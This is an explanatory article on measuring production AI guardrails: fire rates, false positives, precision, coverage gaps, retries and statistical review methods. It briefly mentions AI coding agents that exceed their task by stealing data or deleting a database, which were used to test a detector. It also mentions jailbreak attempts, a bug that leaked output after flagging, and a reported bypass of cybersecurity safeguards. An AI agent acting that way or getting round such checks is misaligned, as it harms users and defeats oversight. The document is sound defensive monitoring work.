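# Monitoring safety guardrails in production: fire rate, false positives, bypass rate and latency budgets

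## What a guardrail does and what its logs can and cannot show

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects requests, responses or the actions the model attempts, and can intervene. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents use guardrails to refuse help with cyberattacks or weapons, to stop private data from leaking, or to keep a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training is not robust enough on its own, and describes the extra checks that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models.

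A guardrail on live traffic writes a log that shows how often it intervened, but finding out whether it intervened on the right requests is much harder.

### The path of a request

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a typical layout, which Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A user sends a request, and the app may attach context such as session data. An input check either blocks the request or passes it to the main model, which may look up documents or call other software before drafting a response. An output check then examines the draft before the user sees it. The model cannot start until the input check finishes, and the user has to wait for both checks. Uber's checks do not cover the steps between them, so they can miss a harmful action that leaves no trace in the final response.

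A service may run several checks at the same point. The example chatbot in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* has three checks on the input and one on the output. The input checks are for unsafe content, off-topic requests, and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a system past its safeguards.

Most checks belong to one of four kinds:

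- Fixed rules look for set patterns, such as a banned string or the digits of a card number. They are fast and predictable, and a paraphrase usually defeats them.
- Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to recognise a category such as toxic language or jailbreak attempts.
- A language model used as judge gets the policy in plain words along with the text, and returns a verdict. Uber's guardrail works this way, with a model that answers in a single token, allow or block. Judges cope best with nuance, but Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost.
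- Probes are small models that read the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The main model has to produce those numbers anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe itself.

Operators also combine them, most often in a cascade, where a cheap check on all traffic passes suspicious items to a costlier one.

When a check flags a request, the system can block it, redact it by cutting out the offending part (such as an email address) and letting the rest through, or fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic used a fallback when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities went to the older Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. One service can mix these actions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation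 with Opus 5*, the type of classifier determines how blocks and fallbacks work.

The system can also log the decision without enforcing it. Teams do this to test a guardrail on live traffic, which is called running it in shadow mode. A guardrail "fires" whenever its decision is to intervene, whatever the system then does with the request.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Classifiers and probes usually produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the guardrail fires. With a threshold of 0.8, the guardrail fires on a request that scores 0.83 but not on one that scores 0.79. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Some judges, such as the prompted language model in Kramár and colleagues' tests, return a yes or no directly, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

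Each request is either harmful or harmless, and the guardrail either fires or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 90% of the harmful requests and fires on 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| | Guardrail fires | Guardrail does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 correct fires | 100 misses | 1,000 |
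| Harmless | 1,998 false positives | 997,002 correct passes | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,898 | 997,102 | 1,000,000 |

Every rate that people quote about guardrails divides one number of this sort by another, and most confusion about them comes from the denominator.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fire rate | share of checked items on which the guardrail fires | 0.29% |
| Prevalence | share of traffic that is truly harmful under the written policy | 0.1% |
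| Recall | share of harmful requests on which the guardrail fires | 90% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful requests that pass (one minus recall) | 10% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless requests on which the guardrail fires | 0.2% |
| Precision | share of fires that were correct | 31% |
| Bypass rate | share of deliberate attempts to get past the guardrail that succeed | not set |

The false positive rate and precision both concern mistaken fires, but they look very different here. The guardrail fires on only 2 in 1,000 harmless requests, yet more than two thirds of its fires are mistakes because harmful requests are so rare. The names of these metrics also vary. Pal and colleagues call the false positive rate the "false-blocked rate" and the miss rate the "false-approved rate".

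A fire rate also needs a stated unit. The example's rate is per request, but Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions, and one session can contain many requests.

The bypass rate counts only attempts by people who are trying to get past the guardrail. Many of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example may come from users who know nothing about jailbreaks, so the bypass rate could be far higher than the 10% miss rate. Each bypass rate also applies only to the technique tested. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That is a bypass rate below 1% for a technique the developer already knew about, and the rate for a new technique could be much higher.

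A guardrail miss does not always lead to a harmful answer. NVIDIA's example chatbot handled 75% of policy violations correctly without guardrails, presumably because the main model declined to answer.

All of these rates except the fire rate depend on someone deciding what counts as harmful, and that decision can change them a lot. Pal and colleagues tested their guardrail on messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and it blocked 92.2% of them. With the same guardrail decisions, the false positive rate was 3.6% when the researchers labelled these messages as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones to allow.

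Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a fire on content outside the classifier's scope. That scope includes dual-use fields such as virology, where the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons, so a fire on a vaccine researcher's virology question can be correct. Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin", which means it sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. These fires still count as false positives, even though they are deliberate.

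### What the log leaves out

*LLM guardrails* (Brown, 2026), a guide from the database company ClickHouse, includes a sample log record. The record lists the time, a request identifier, the name of the check, the stage (output), the verdict (redact), the type of text detected (an email address), a confidence of 0.97, a delay of 12 milliseconds, and the versions of the model and the app. It has no field for whether the text really contained an email address. The check cannot supply that information beyond the verdict it has already produced, and the confidence value comes from the same check, so it cannot independently confirm the verdict.

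So the log yields the fire rate directly and none of the rates that depend on the truth. A standard identity from the study of imperfect tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models used as judges, shows how they connect. Every fire lands on either a harmful request or a harmless one, so:

**fire rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate**

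For the example, that gives 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.002 = 0.0009 + 0.001998 = 0.002898, or 0.29%. The log supplies the left side. The right side has three unknowns, and one equation cannot settle three unknowns. Very different services can produce the same count of fires:

| Service (1,000,000 requests a day) | Harmful requests | Correct fires | False positives | Misses | Total fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
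| The running example | 1,000 | 900 | 1,998 | 100 | 2,898 |
| A guardrail that fires at random | 1,000 | 3 | 2,895 | 997 | 2,898 |
| A weaker guardrail under heavier misuse | 5,000 | 2,500 | 398 | 2,500 | 2,898 |

A dashboard that shows only the fire rate would look the same for all three, including the one that runs on dice.

False positives cannot outnumber fires, so the example service wrongly stops at most 2,898 harmless requests a day. Misses are among the 997,102 requests that passed, and the log gives no useful upper limit on their number.

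*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a month of running Anthropic's guardrail against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in shadow mode on live traffic. The guardrail fired on 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an older system described in an earlier paper. The 2026 paper presents this as progress on false positives, and the fire rate does show that at most 0.05% of queries were false positives. But the paper's comparison of systems treats a lower fire rate as simply better, even though a guardrail that was switched off would have a fire rate of zero. In the same paper, an earlier version of the guardrail fired less often (0.036%), yet testers paid to attack it found serious vulnerabilities at a higher rate, 0.00878 per thousand queries against 0.00505. The second figure rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000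 attempts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, the fire rates alone could not show which system was harder to break.

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That lower fire rate alone doesn't show that the classifier improved, because one that had stopped detecting harmful requests would produce a similar drop. The evidence for an improvement comes from a separate check, in which Anthropic says the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use biology.

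### Where the missing numbers come from

Live traffic arrives without labels, and a guardrail's own actions make some labels harder to get. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, lists labels that come late, labels that never come, and labels that disappear because the system took corrective action. Blocking a request causes the last problem because the main model never answers it, so nobody learns what the answer would have been.

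*CorrectGuard* (2026) warns that recall and false positive rates measured on a test set may be a poor guide to production when live traffic differs from the test data. Some test sets are not designed to resemble live traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for one guardrail, based on 29 cases, many of which the paper's authors wrote to get past that guardrail's pattern list. The paper says these figures should not be read as production rates.

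Small errors in borrowed numbers can cause large errors in the estimated prevalence. Rearranging the identity gives prevalence = (fire rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate). With the example's true values, this correctly gives 1,000 harmful requests a day. If the operator believes the false positive rate is 0.25% when it is really 0.2%, the estimate falls to about 443. If the operator believes it is 0.3%, the estimate is −114.

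If a guardrail flags nothing, no correction to its fire rate can recover the true failure rate without independent human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found this for a language-model judge that checked the quality of transaction agents, and the same arithmetic applies to guardrails.

Reviewers therefore have to label live requests, and they can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the fires. In the example, they would find about 31% of fires correct, which implies roughly 1,998 false positives a day. Dividing that by the day's million requests gives a false positive rate of about 0.2%. The operator doesn't need to know the exact prevalence because nearly all traffic is harmless.

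Estimating recall requires a sample of the requests that passed. The sample gives an estimate of the misses, and adding the correct fires gives the total number of harmful requests, which is enough to calculate both recall and prevalence. This sample is much harder to use because the example has only about one miss in every 10,000 passes. Neither sample gives the bypass rate, which testers have to measure by attacking the guardrail and counting how often they get through.

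## Counting how often a guardrail fires

Operators can calculate the fire rate directly from the log, but it is easy to get wrong. On the example service, the same guardrail has a fire rate of 0.29% or 0.86%, depending on how the operator counts people who resend a blocked request.

### What to record for each check

Each check should write one record every time it runs, even when it doesn't fire, and all records for one request should share an identifier. According to Pal and colleagues, Uber's guardrail records the decision, the agent involved, whether the check ran on the input or the output, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. A guardrail that produces a score needs a few more fields.

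| Field | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Request, session and user identifiers | To count fires per request, per session or per user |
| Decision and score | To work out how often the guardrail would have fired at another threshold |
| Rule or category | To separate, say, cybersecurity fires from privacy fires |
| Guardrail version and threshold | To know which settings produced the decision |
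| Main model version | Because a new model writes different responses for the output check to read |
| Delay | To see what the check costs users in waiting time |
| Timeout or error | To separate requests that passed from requests that nothing checked |
| Final action | To know what the user actually received |

The decision and the final action need separate fields because they can differ. In shadow mode, the user gets the answer even when the decision is "fire". A bug can also make them differ. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people tried to break an early version of Anthropic's guardrail. One contestant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, but the cause was a deployment bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output check had flagged a response. A log with only the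 decision would have listed those responses as stopped.

A service with several checks also has to avoid counting one request twice. Suppose a jailbreak check fires on 2,000 of the example's requests, an unsafe-content check fires on 1,500, and both fire on 602. Adding the two counts gives 3,500 fires, or 0.35%, but the guardrail as a whole fired on 2,898 requests, or 0.29%. A cascade inflates the count much more if the operator counts every request that the first stage sends to the second as a fire. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, 110 times the share that the whole system flagged.

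Some output checks score a response repeatedly while the model is writing it, and stop the response as soon as one score crosses the threshold. For these checks, the record should hold the highest score, and the whole response should count as one item.

None of these fields requires the text of the prompt. Uber keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics. When its engineers need text for debugging or refining the policy, they keep samples with sensitive parts removed or cut down, limit who can read them, and delete them after a set period. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, requires any tool that captures prompts to let operators turn capture off, partly because users may type sensitive information.

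The category field can leak text too, so it should hold a label such as "email address" and never the address itself. An operator who wants to recognise repeated prompts can store a keyed hash, which is a code computed from the text and a secret key. Identical prompts get identical codes, and nobody without the key can check whether a guessed prompt matches a stored code.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of requests that the guardrail finished checking. A request can go unchecked because the check timed out or crashed, or because a developer added a new route to the model and forgot to connect the guardrail. In the last case, the guardrail's log has no record of the request, so the operator has to count requests separately where they enter the service and divide the number of completed checks by that count. For an output check, the denominator is the number of responses the model drafted,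 since a request blocked at the input never produces one.

Timeouts are the most misleading gap. Some services let a request through when the check takes too long, and a simple count then counts it as having passed the check. The table shows the effect on the example service, assuming the guardrail would have performed equally well on the requests it didn't check.

| Timeouts | Coverage | Fires | Fires ÷ all requests | Fires ÷ checked requests | Harmful requests that got past |
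|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2,898 | 0.290% | 0.290% | 100 |
| 10% of requests, at random | 90% | 2,608 | 0.261% | 0.290% | 190 |
| 1% of requests, but 20% of harmful ones | 99% | 2,698 | 0.270% | 0.273% | 280 |

In the second row, the number of harmful requests that get past the guardrail nearly doubles, while the fire rate falls by a tenth. That fall could be mistaken for a quiet day or a fix for false positives. Dividing by checked requests brings the fire rate back to 0.290%, but only the coverage figure shows that some requests went unchecked.

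The third row is worse, but this is hard to see from coverage alone. Timeouts could plausibly affect harmful requests most, because long prompts take longer to check and some jailbreaks flood the model with very long prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 paper. Operators should therefore track coverage by prompt length as well as in total.

Other services refuse whatever they can't check. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts over 4,096 tokens before its model reads them, and Pal and colleagues report that these prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. On the example service, the same share would produce 21,000 length rejections a day, compared with fewer than 2,898 real fires. If the operator counted both as fires, the fire rate would mostly measure how often people send overlong prompts. Uber tracks these rejections separately from its block rates.

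### Requests, steps, sessions and users

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a guardrail that checks every step has dozens of opportunities to fire wrongly. If the false positive rate per step is p and errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions of n steps with at least one false fire is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At the example's rate of 0.2% per step, the chance of at least one false fire in a 50-step session is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. The chance is 2% for 10 steps and 33% for 200. To keep false fires to 1% of 50-step sessions, the operator would need a rate of about 0.02% per step, a tenth of the example's rate.

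Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the guardrail rereads the whole conversation at each step, a harmless phrase that sets it off at step 3 will still be there at step 4. In the most clustered case, a few sessions would have a false fire at every step, and only 0.2% of sessions would have any. If no session had more than one false fire, 10% of sessions would have one, so the 9.5% figure for independent errors is close to the worst case. A log with session identifiers gives the share of sessions with at least one fire, so the operator doesn't have to infer it from the total number of fires.

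The session rate matters most when a single fire ends the task. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent guardrail that judges each action before the agent carries it out, then passes, holds or blocks it. A hold or block ends the guardrail's run, so one false positive at step 12 can interrupt a task whose first eleven steps were fine. The researchers set the thresholds on safe agent runs and also report early warnings per run. The guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs where danger built up over many steps.

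Converting a session fire rate into a request fire rate requires knowing how many requests each session contains. At launch, Anthropic gave a ceiling of 5% of sessions for Fable 5. That rate corresponds to 5% of requests if every session has one request, but only about 0.1% if every session has 50 requests and fires are independent.

Counting by user instead of by request measures how many people the guardrail affects. One account running an automated script could cause 1,000 of the example's 2,898 fires. Without that account, the fire rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.29%, but the share of users who saw a fire would barely change. The request rate is still useful for planning how much traffic a fallback model will have to handle.

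### Retries after a block

People who get blocked often reword the request and try again. Suppose the example's million requests are all first attempts, and everyone the guardrail blocks tries twice more and gets blocked both times. These retries raise the fire rate to 0.86% (8,694 fires in 1,005,796 requests), even though the guardrail is as accurate as before and has blocked the same people over the same questions.

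Users never see a block in shadow mode, so they don't retry in response to one. A guardrail will therefore probably have a higher fire rate per request after launch than in shadow mode, even with the same threshold and users.

A keyed hash catches only exact repeats. The simplest way to catch reworded ones is to group them by time. Sharma and colleagues used time windows to estimate how many hours their contestants had spent attacking the guardrail. They divided time into equal windows, counted a contestant as active in any window with at least one query, and multiplied the number of active windows by the window length. Cunningham and colleagues later did the same with five-minute windows and arrived at 1,736 hours. Both papers used the windows only to estimate hours of effort, and the 0.05% fire rate in the later paper is a share of queries.

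The same windows work for retries. Suppose the guardrail blocks a user's request at 10:01 and two rewordings at 10:02 and 10:04. At 10:12 the user asks about something else and gets an answer. The guardrail fired on three of the four requests. With five-minute windows, it fired in one of the two windows in which the user was active.

Fixed windows can split a run of retries. If the last rewording had arrived at 10:06, the run would have counted as two windows with fires. Starting a new group only after five minutes of silence avoids this. The right gap depends on the service. Sharma and colleagues fitted theirs to the hours that 69 contestants reported in a survey. An operator could instead have reviewers mark the retries in a sample of conversations, then choose the gap that best reproduces their marks.

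Windows also merge unrelated requests. If the example's million first attempts fell into 300,000 active windows, and no two fires shared a window, the fire rate per window would be 0.97%. That rate is valid, but it isn't comparable to a rate per request. The operator can get a comparable rate by merging only the retries that follow a fire, which brings the example back to 2,898 fires in 1,000,000 requests. The raw count is also worth keeping, because a run of blocks that ends in a pass may be someone finding a way around the guardrail.

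Software can retry far faster than people can. To check whether this distorted their estimate of 4,720 hours, Sharma and colleagues left out queries that arrived at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate, and the estimate changed by less than 150 hours. The effect could be larger on a service with more automated traffic, whose operator should count people and software separately.

### Comparing published fire rates

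Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is not a fire rate, but Anthropic's announcement of its newer system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, compares it with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues found when they tested that system, and reports an 87% drop.

In a 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues compared how often the model refused with and without the guardrail in 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the guardrail, or about 19 more conversations. This difference leaves out fires on requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the fire rate may well have been higher than 0.38%. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the paper that the increase was not statistically significant.

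The two papers contain several other figures that a reader could pick as the "old" rate:

| Figure | What it measures | Traffic | Forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025, prototype) | Share of traffic refused | Claude.ai | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| 1.74% (2025, improved) | What the paper calls the false positive rate | Claude.ai | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
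| 0.38% (2025, improved) | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons only |
| 0.073% (2026, "last generation") | Share of queries refused | Production traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| 0.050% (2026, final system) | Share of queries flagged in shadow mode | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

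The final system's rate of 0.05% is 97% lower than the 1.74% figure, 87% lower than the 0.38% and 32% lower than the 0.073%. The last comparison is the fairest, since the 0.073% comes from Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design and is a measure of the same thing. An 87% drop is therefore a poor description of what the new design achieved. Two intermediate systems in the same paper fired even less often than the final system, whose rate is about 39% higher than the lower of the two.

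Even the 32% is uncertain, because the production figures may come from different models, which could mean different users and different work. In the attack tests, the last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the intermediate ones guarded Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement of the newer system describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although that figure also includes any correct fires.

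Two guardrails with thresholds set to fire equally often on one set of conversations can fire at very different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation system and one intermediate system so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In production, the last-generation system's rate was 0.073%, almost twice the intermediate system's 0.038%.

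The reliable way to compare two guardrails is to run both in shadow mode on the same live requests, each at the threshold the operator plans to use, and count their fires by the same rule. A sample of 5,000 requests is far too small to distinguish a 0.05% fire rate from a 0.073% one, because the first guardrail would fire two or three times and the second three or four. If requests are independent, the operator would need up to about 180,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The example service handles that many in under five hours, but a full week would also cover the difference between working days and weekends.

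## Estimating how many blocks were mistakes

People use "false positive rate" for two different figures. On the example service, the guardrail fires on 0.2% of harmless requests, which is the false positive rate in the standard sense. The share of its fires that are mistakes is 69%, which is one minus precision.

The mix-up matters when someone sets a target. Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI*, a guide from the software vendor Galileo, defines the false positive rate as the share of blocked requests that were harmless, and recommends keeping it below 2%. But the figure it gives as an illustration is for the other rate, the share of harmless requests that were blocked. For the example guardrail, which correctly blocks 900 requests a day, a 2% limit allows about 18 mistakes a day if it applies to the first rate and 19,980 if it applies to the second.

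### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Recall and the false positive rate give the chance of a fire on a request already known to be harmful or harmless. Precision runs the other way, from a fire to the chance that the request was harmful, and Bayes' rule connects them:

**precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)**

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and sets off the guardrail, and the denominator is the fire rate. In the example, this gives 0.0009 ÷ 0.002898, or 31%.

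The same rule is easier to do in your head as a ratio:

**correct fires ÷ false positives = (harmful ÷ harmless requests) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)**

The example guardrail is 450 times as likely to fire on a harmful request as on a harmless one. But the service gets 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so false positives outnumber correct fires by more than two to one.

A detector that does well in a test can therefore raise mostly false alarms in production. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of catching AI coding agents that go beyond their task, for example by stealing data or deleting a database. The best detector, a small language model that judged each step, caught 95.4% of 108 bad runs and fired on 5.6% of 108 clean ones. The paper calculates a precision of about 60% if 8.1% of runs are bad, as in its larger test set. If only 0.1% are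 bad, as in the example, the same two rates give a precision of 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for each real one.

| Prevalence | Precision of the example guardrail | Precision of the StepShield detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 8.1% | 98% | 60% |
| 1% | 82% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 4.3% | 0.17% |

Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% a conservative base rate because other work reports higher failure rates for agents. But several of those rates come from safety benchmarks, and an operator whose agents mostly do routine work should expect far fewer bad runs.

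Even the 0.60 precision is uncertain. The 5.6% false positive rate comes from six false alarms in 108 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, and the precision at 8.1% anywhere from 0.77 down to 0.42. Language models also generated all the runs, and each clean run shared its task with a bad one. Ordinary work might be easier to tell apart from misuse, or it might contain oddities that the generated runs lack.

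The same problem arose decades ago in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) imagines a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The paper also cites studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false, although nobody had tested this in computer security. The same concern applies to guardrails that hold requests for a human to check. When a guardrail blocks automatically, there is no reviewer to start ignoring it, and its mistakes fall on users, whose legitimate requests are refused.

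Axelsson's main conclusion was that false alarms limit a detector's value much more than missed intrusions do. The same is true of the example service, where raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 31% to 33%, but halving the false positive rate would increase it to 47%.

### Reviewing a sample of fires

Nobody knows the prevalence in advance, so the operator has to get precision from a reviewed sample of fires.

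The sample should cover at least a full week and come from all fires, after merging the retries that follow a block. Without the merge, someone who rewords a question ten times gets ten chances to enter the sample. Reviewing only the highest-scoring fires, or only those that drew complaints, would give the precision for those fires alone. If the operator deletes prompt text quickly for privacy, the system has to decide at random whether to keep each prompt when the guardrail fires. The example service has 20,286 fires a week, so keeping the text of about 1 in 50 gives 400 to review.

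Two people then separately label each fire, deciding only whether the written policy covers the request. They shouldn't see the guardrail's score or each other's labels. At Uber, Pal and colleagues follow a similar rule with a model as the reviewer, showing it the interaction and the policy but not the guardrail's decision. If the sample contains only fires, reviewers know the decision anyway. Mixing in some requests that passed makes the decision harder to guess, and the operator can leave those requests out when calculating precision.

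Suppose the two reviewers label the 400 fires like this:

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harmful | 104 | 22 |
| Reviewer A: harmless | 18 | 256 |

They agree on 360 of 400, or 90%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who both call most fires harmless will often agree without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

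Reviewer A calls 31.5% of the fires harmful and B calls 30.5% harmful, so they would agree by chance on 57% of them (0.315 × 0.305 + 0.685 × 0.695). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, Felicia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 among annotators with security backgrounds who marked the step at which an agent went wrong.

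A third reviewer settles the 40 disputed fires and finds 20 of them harmful. That makes 124 correct fires out of 400, a precision of 31%. The usual 95% margin for a share p in a sample of n is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 400), or about 4.5 points, so precision probably lies between 26.5% and 35.5%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,050 reviews. The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If all 400 fires were correct, it would give a margin of zero, but the share of wrong fires could still be as high as about 0.75% (three divided by the sample size).

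More reviews don't help with the disputed cases. Precision would have been 26% if the third reviewer had called all 40 harmless and 36% if they had called all 40 harmful. That range is as wide as the sampling margin, and it comes from ambiguity in the policy. If most disputes concern the same kind of request, such as questions about how a known piece of malware works, someone needs to decide how the policy applies to those requests and write it down. Otherwise, measured precision can shift when the reviewers change, even if the guardrail hasn't.

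Precision then converts into a false positive rate:

**false positive rate = fire rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − prevalence)**

The last term is almost 1, so the example rate is again 0.20%, with a sampling margin of about 0.19% to 0.21%. This means the guardrail wrongly stops roughly 1,870 to 2,130 requests a day. That range is narrow for 400 reviews. A random sample of 400 requests from all traffic would contain about one fire, which is too few to estimate the rate.

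### Appeals, thumbs-down reports and retries

Users already complain about some mistaken blocks. Counting those complaints instead of paying reviewers can bias the estimate, because the users who complain are not a random sample of those the guardrail blocked.

If the example service has an appeals button, and 5% of wrongly stopped users and 1% of correctly stopped users appeal, the operator gets about 109 appeals a day, of which 92% are justified. If more of the wrongly stopped users leave without appealing, so that only 2% appeal, while 20% of correctly stopped users do, the operator gets 220 appeals a day, of which 18% are justified. The guardrail's precision is 31% in both cases. Moving the button or adding a form could also change the number of appeals without any change in the guardrail.

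Thumbs-down reports have the same problem and three others. Correct blocks also annoy users, so they get thumbs-downs too. If the service falls back to a weaker model, a thumbs-down may only mean that the answer was poor. In shadow mode, nothing is blocked, so users have no blocks to report.

A retry shows that the user still wants an answer, whether they are a frustrated nurse or a determined attacker. It is a little more informative when the reworded request gets through, but the user may have either dropped a phrase that set off the guardrail by accident or found a bypass. A reviewer can usually tell which by reading both versions, but the log doesn't show which happened. Users who give up after one block leave no retry, so a guardrail that drives people away would look better on this measure than one that only irritates them.

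These signals are good for finding kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought of. The operator can also use them in the estimate without distorting it, by reviewing all the appealed fires and a random sample of the rest, then weighting each group by its share of all fires. In the case with 109 appeals, 9 of the appealed fires (8%) were correct, as were 32% of the other 2,789, so the weighted average is again 31%.

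### Grading more fires with a language model

Human review is slow, so an operator may want a language model to grade every fire afterward. The grader can be larger and slower than the guardrail, because no user is waiting for it. But the grader also makes mistakes, and averaging over thousands of fires doesn't remove them. Pal and colleagues therefore don't count a disagreement between the grader and the guardrail as an error. At Uber, independent reviewers settle the disagreements and also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

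Suppose the grader labels all 20,286 of the week's fires, and people label a random 400 of them. People found 124 of the 400 harmful, and the grader labelled 112 of those harmful, so its sensitivity is 90%. People found the other 276 harmless, and the grader labelled 221 of those harmless, so its specificity is 80%. The grader labels 42% of the remaining 19,886 fires harmful. Using 42% as the guardrail's precision would overstate it by 11 points.

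One of the two standard ways to correct for the grader's errors is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the grader's two accuracy rates. It was originally a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with a confidence interval and a method for choosing which items people should label.

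**precision = (share graded harmful + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the example, the formula gives (0.420 + 0.801 − 1) ÷ (0.903 + 0.801 − 1), or 31.4%. The same formula produced a negative prevalence when the operator's false positive rate was slightly off. It is more reliable here because about a third of fires are harmful, so the effect of a small error in the specificity is no longer large compared with the result.

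Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It measures how much the grader overcounts on the labelled fires and subtracts that:

**precision = share graded harmful − (grader's share − reviewers' share, both on the labelled fires)**

The grader called 167 of the 400 labelled fires harmful and the reviewers called 124 harmful, so the grader overcounted by 10.75 percentage points. Subtracting that from 42% gives 31.25%.

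A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

**precision = reviewers' share + λ × (grader's share on the other fires − grader's share on the labelled fires)**

With λ at 0, the grader has no influence. With λ at 1, the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value depends on how closely the grader tracks the reviewers, and here it is about 0.6. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* give the following margins:

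| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 31.0% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 31.4% | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 31.3% | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 31.2% | ±3.4 points |

With this grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no method is more efficient than PPI++ with the best λ when labels are yes or no. The gain is still modest. Adding nearly 20,000 grades narrows the margin as much as raising the number of human labels from 400 to about 700. A grader that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of fire would narrow the margin much further, to about 2.2 points.

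A poor grader can make the Rogan–Gladen correction useless, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a number called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and the corrected estimate's margin of error grows as J shrinks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading biology answers from Gemma 3, too low to distinguish from guessing, and 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5.

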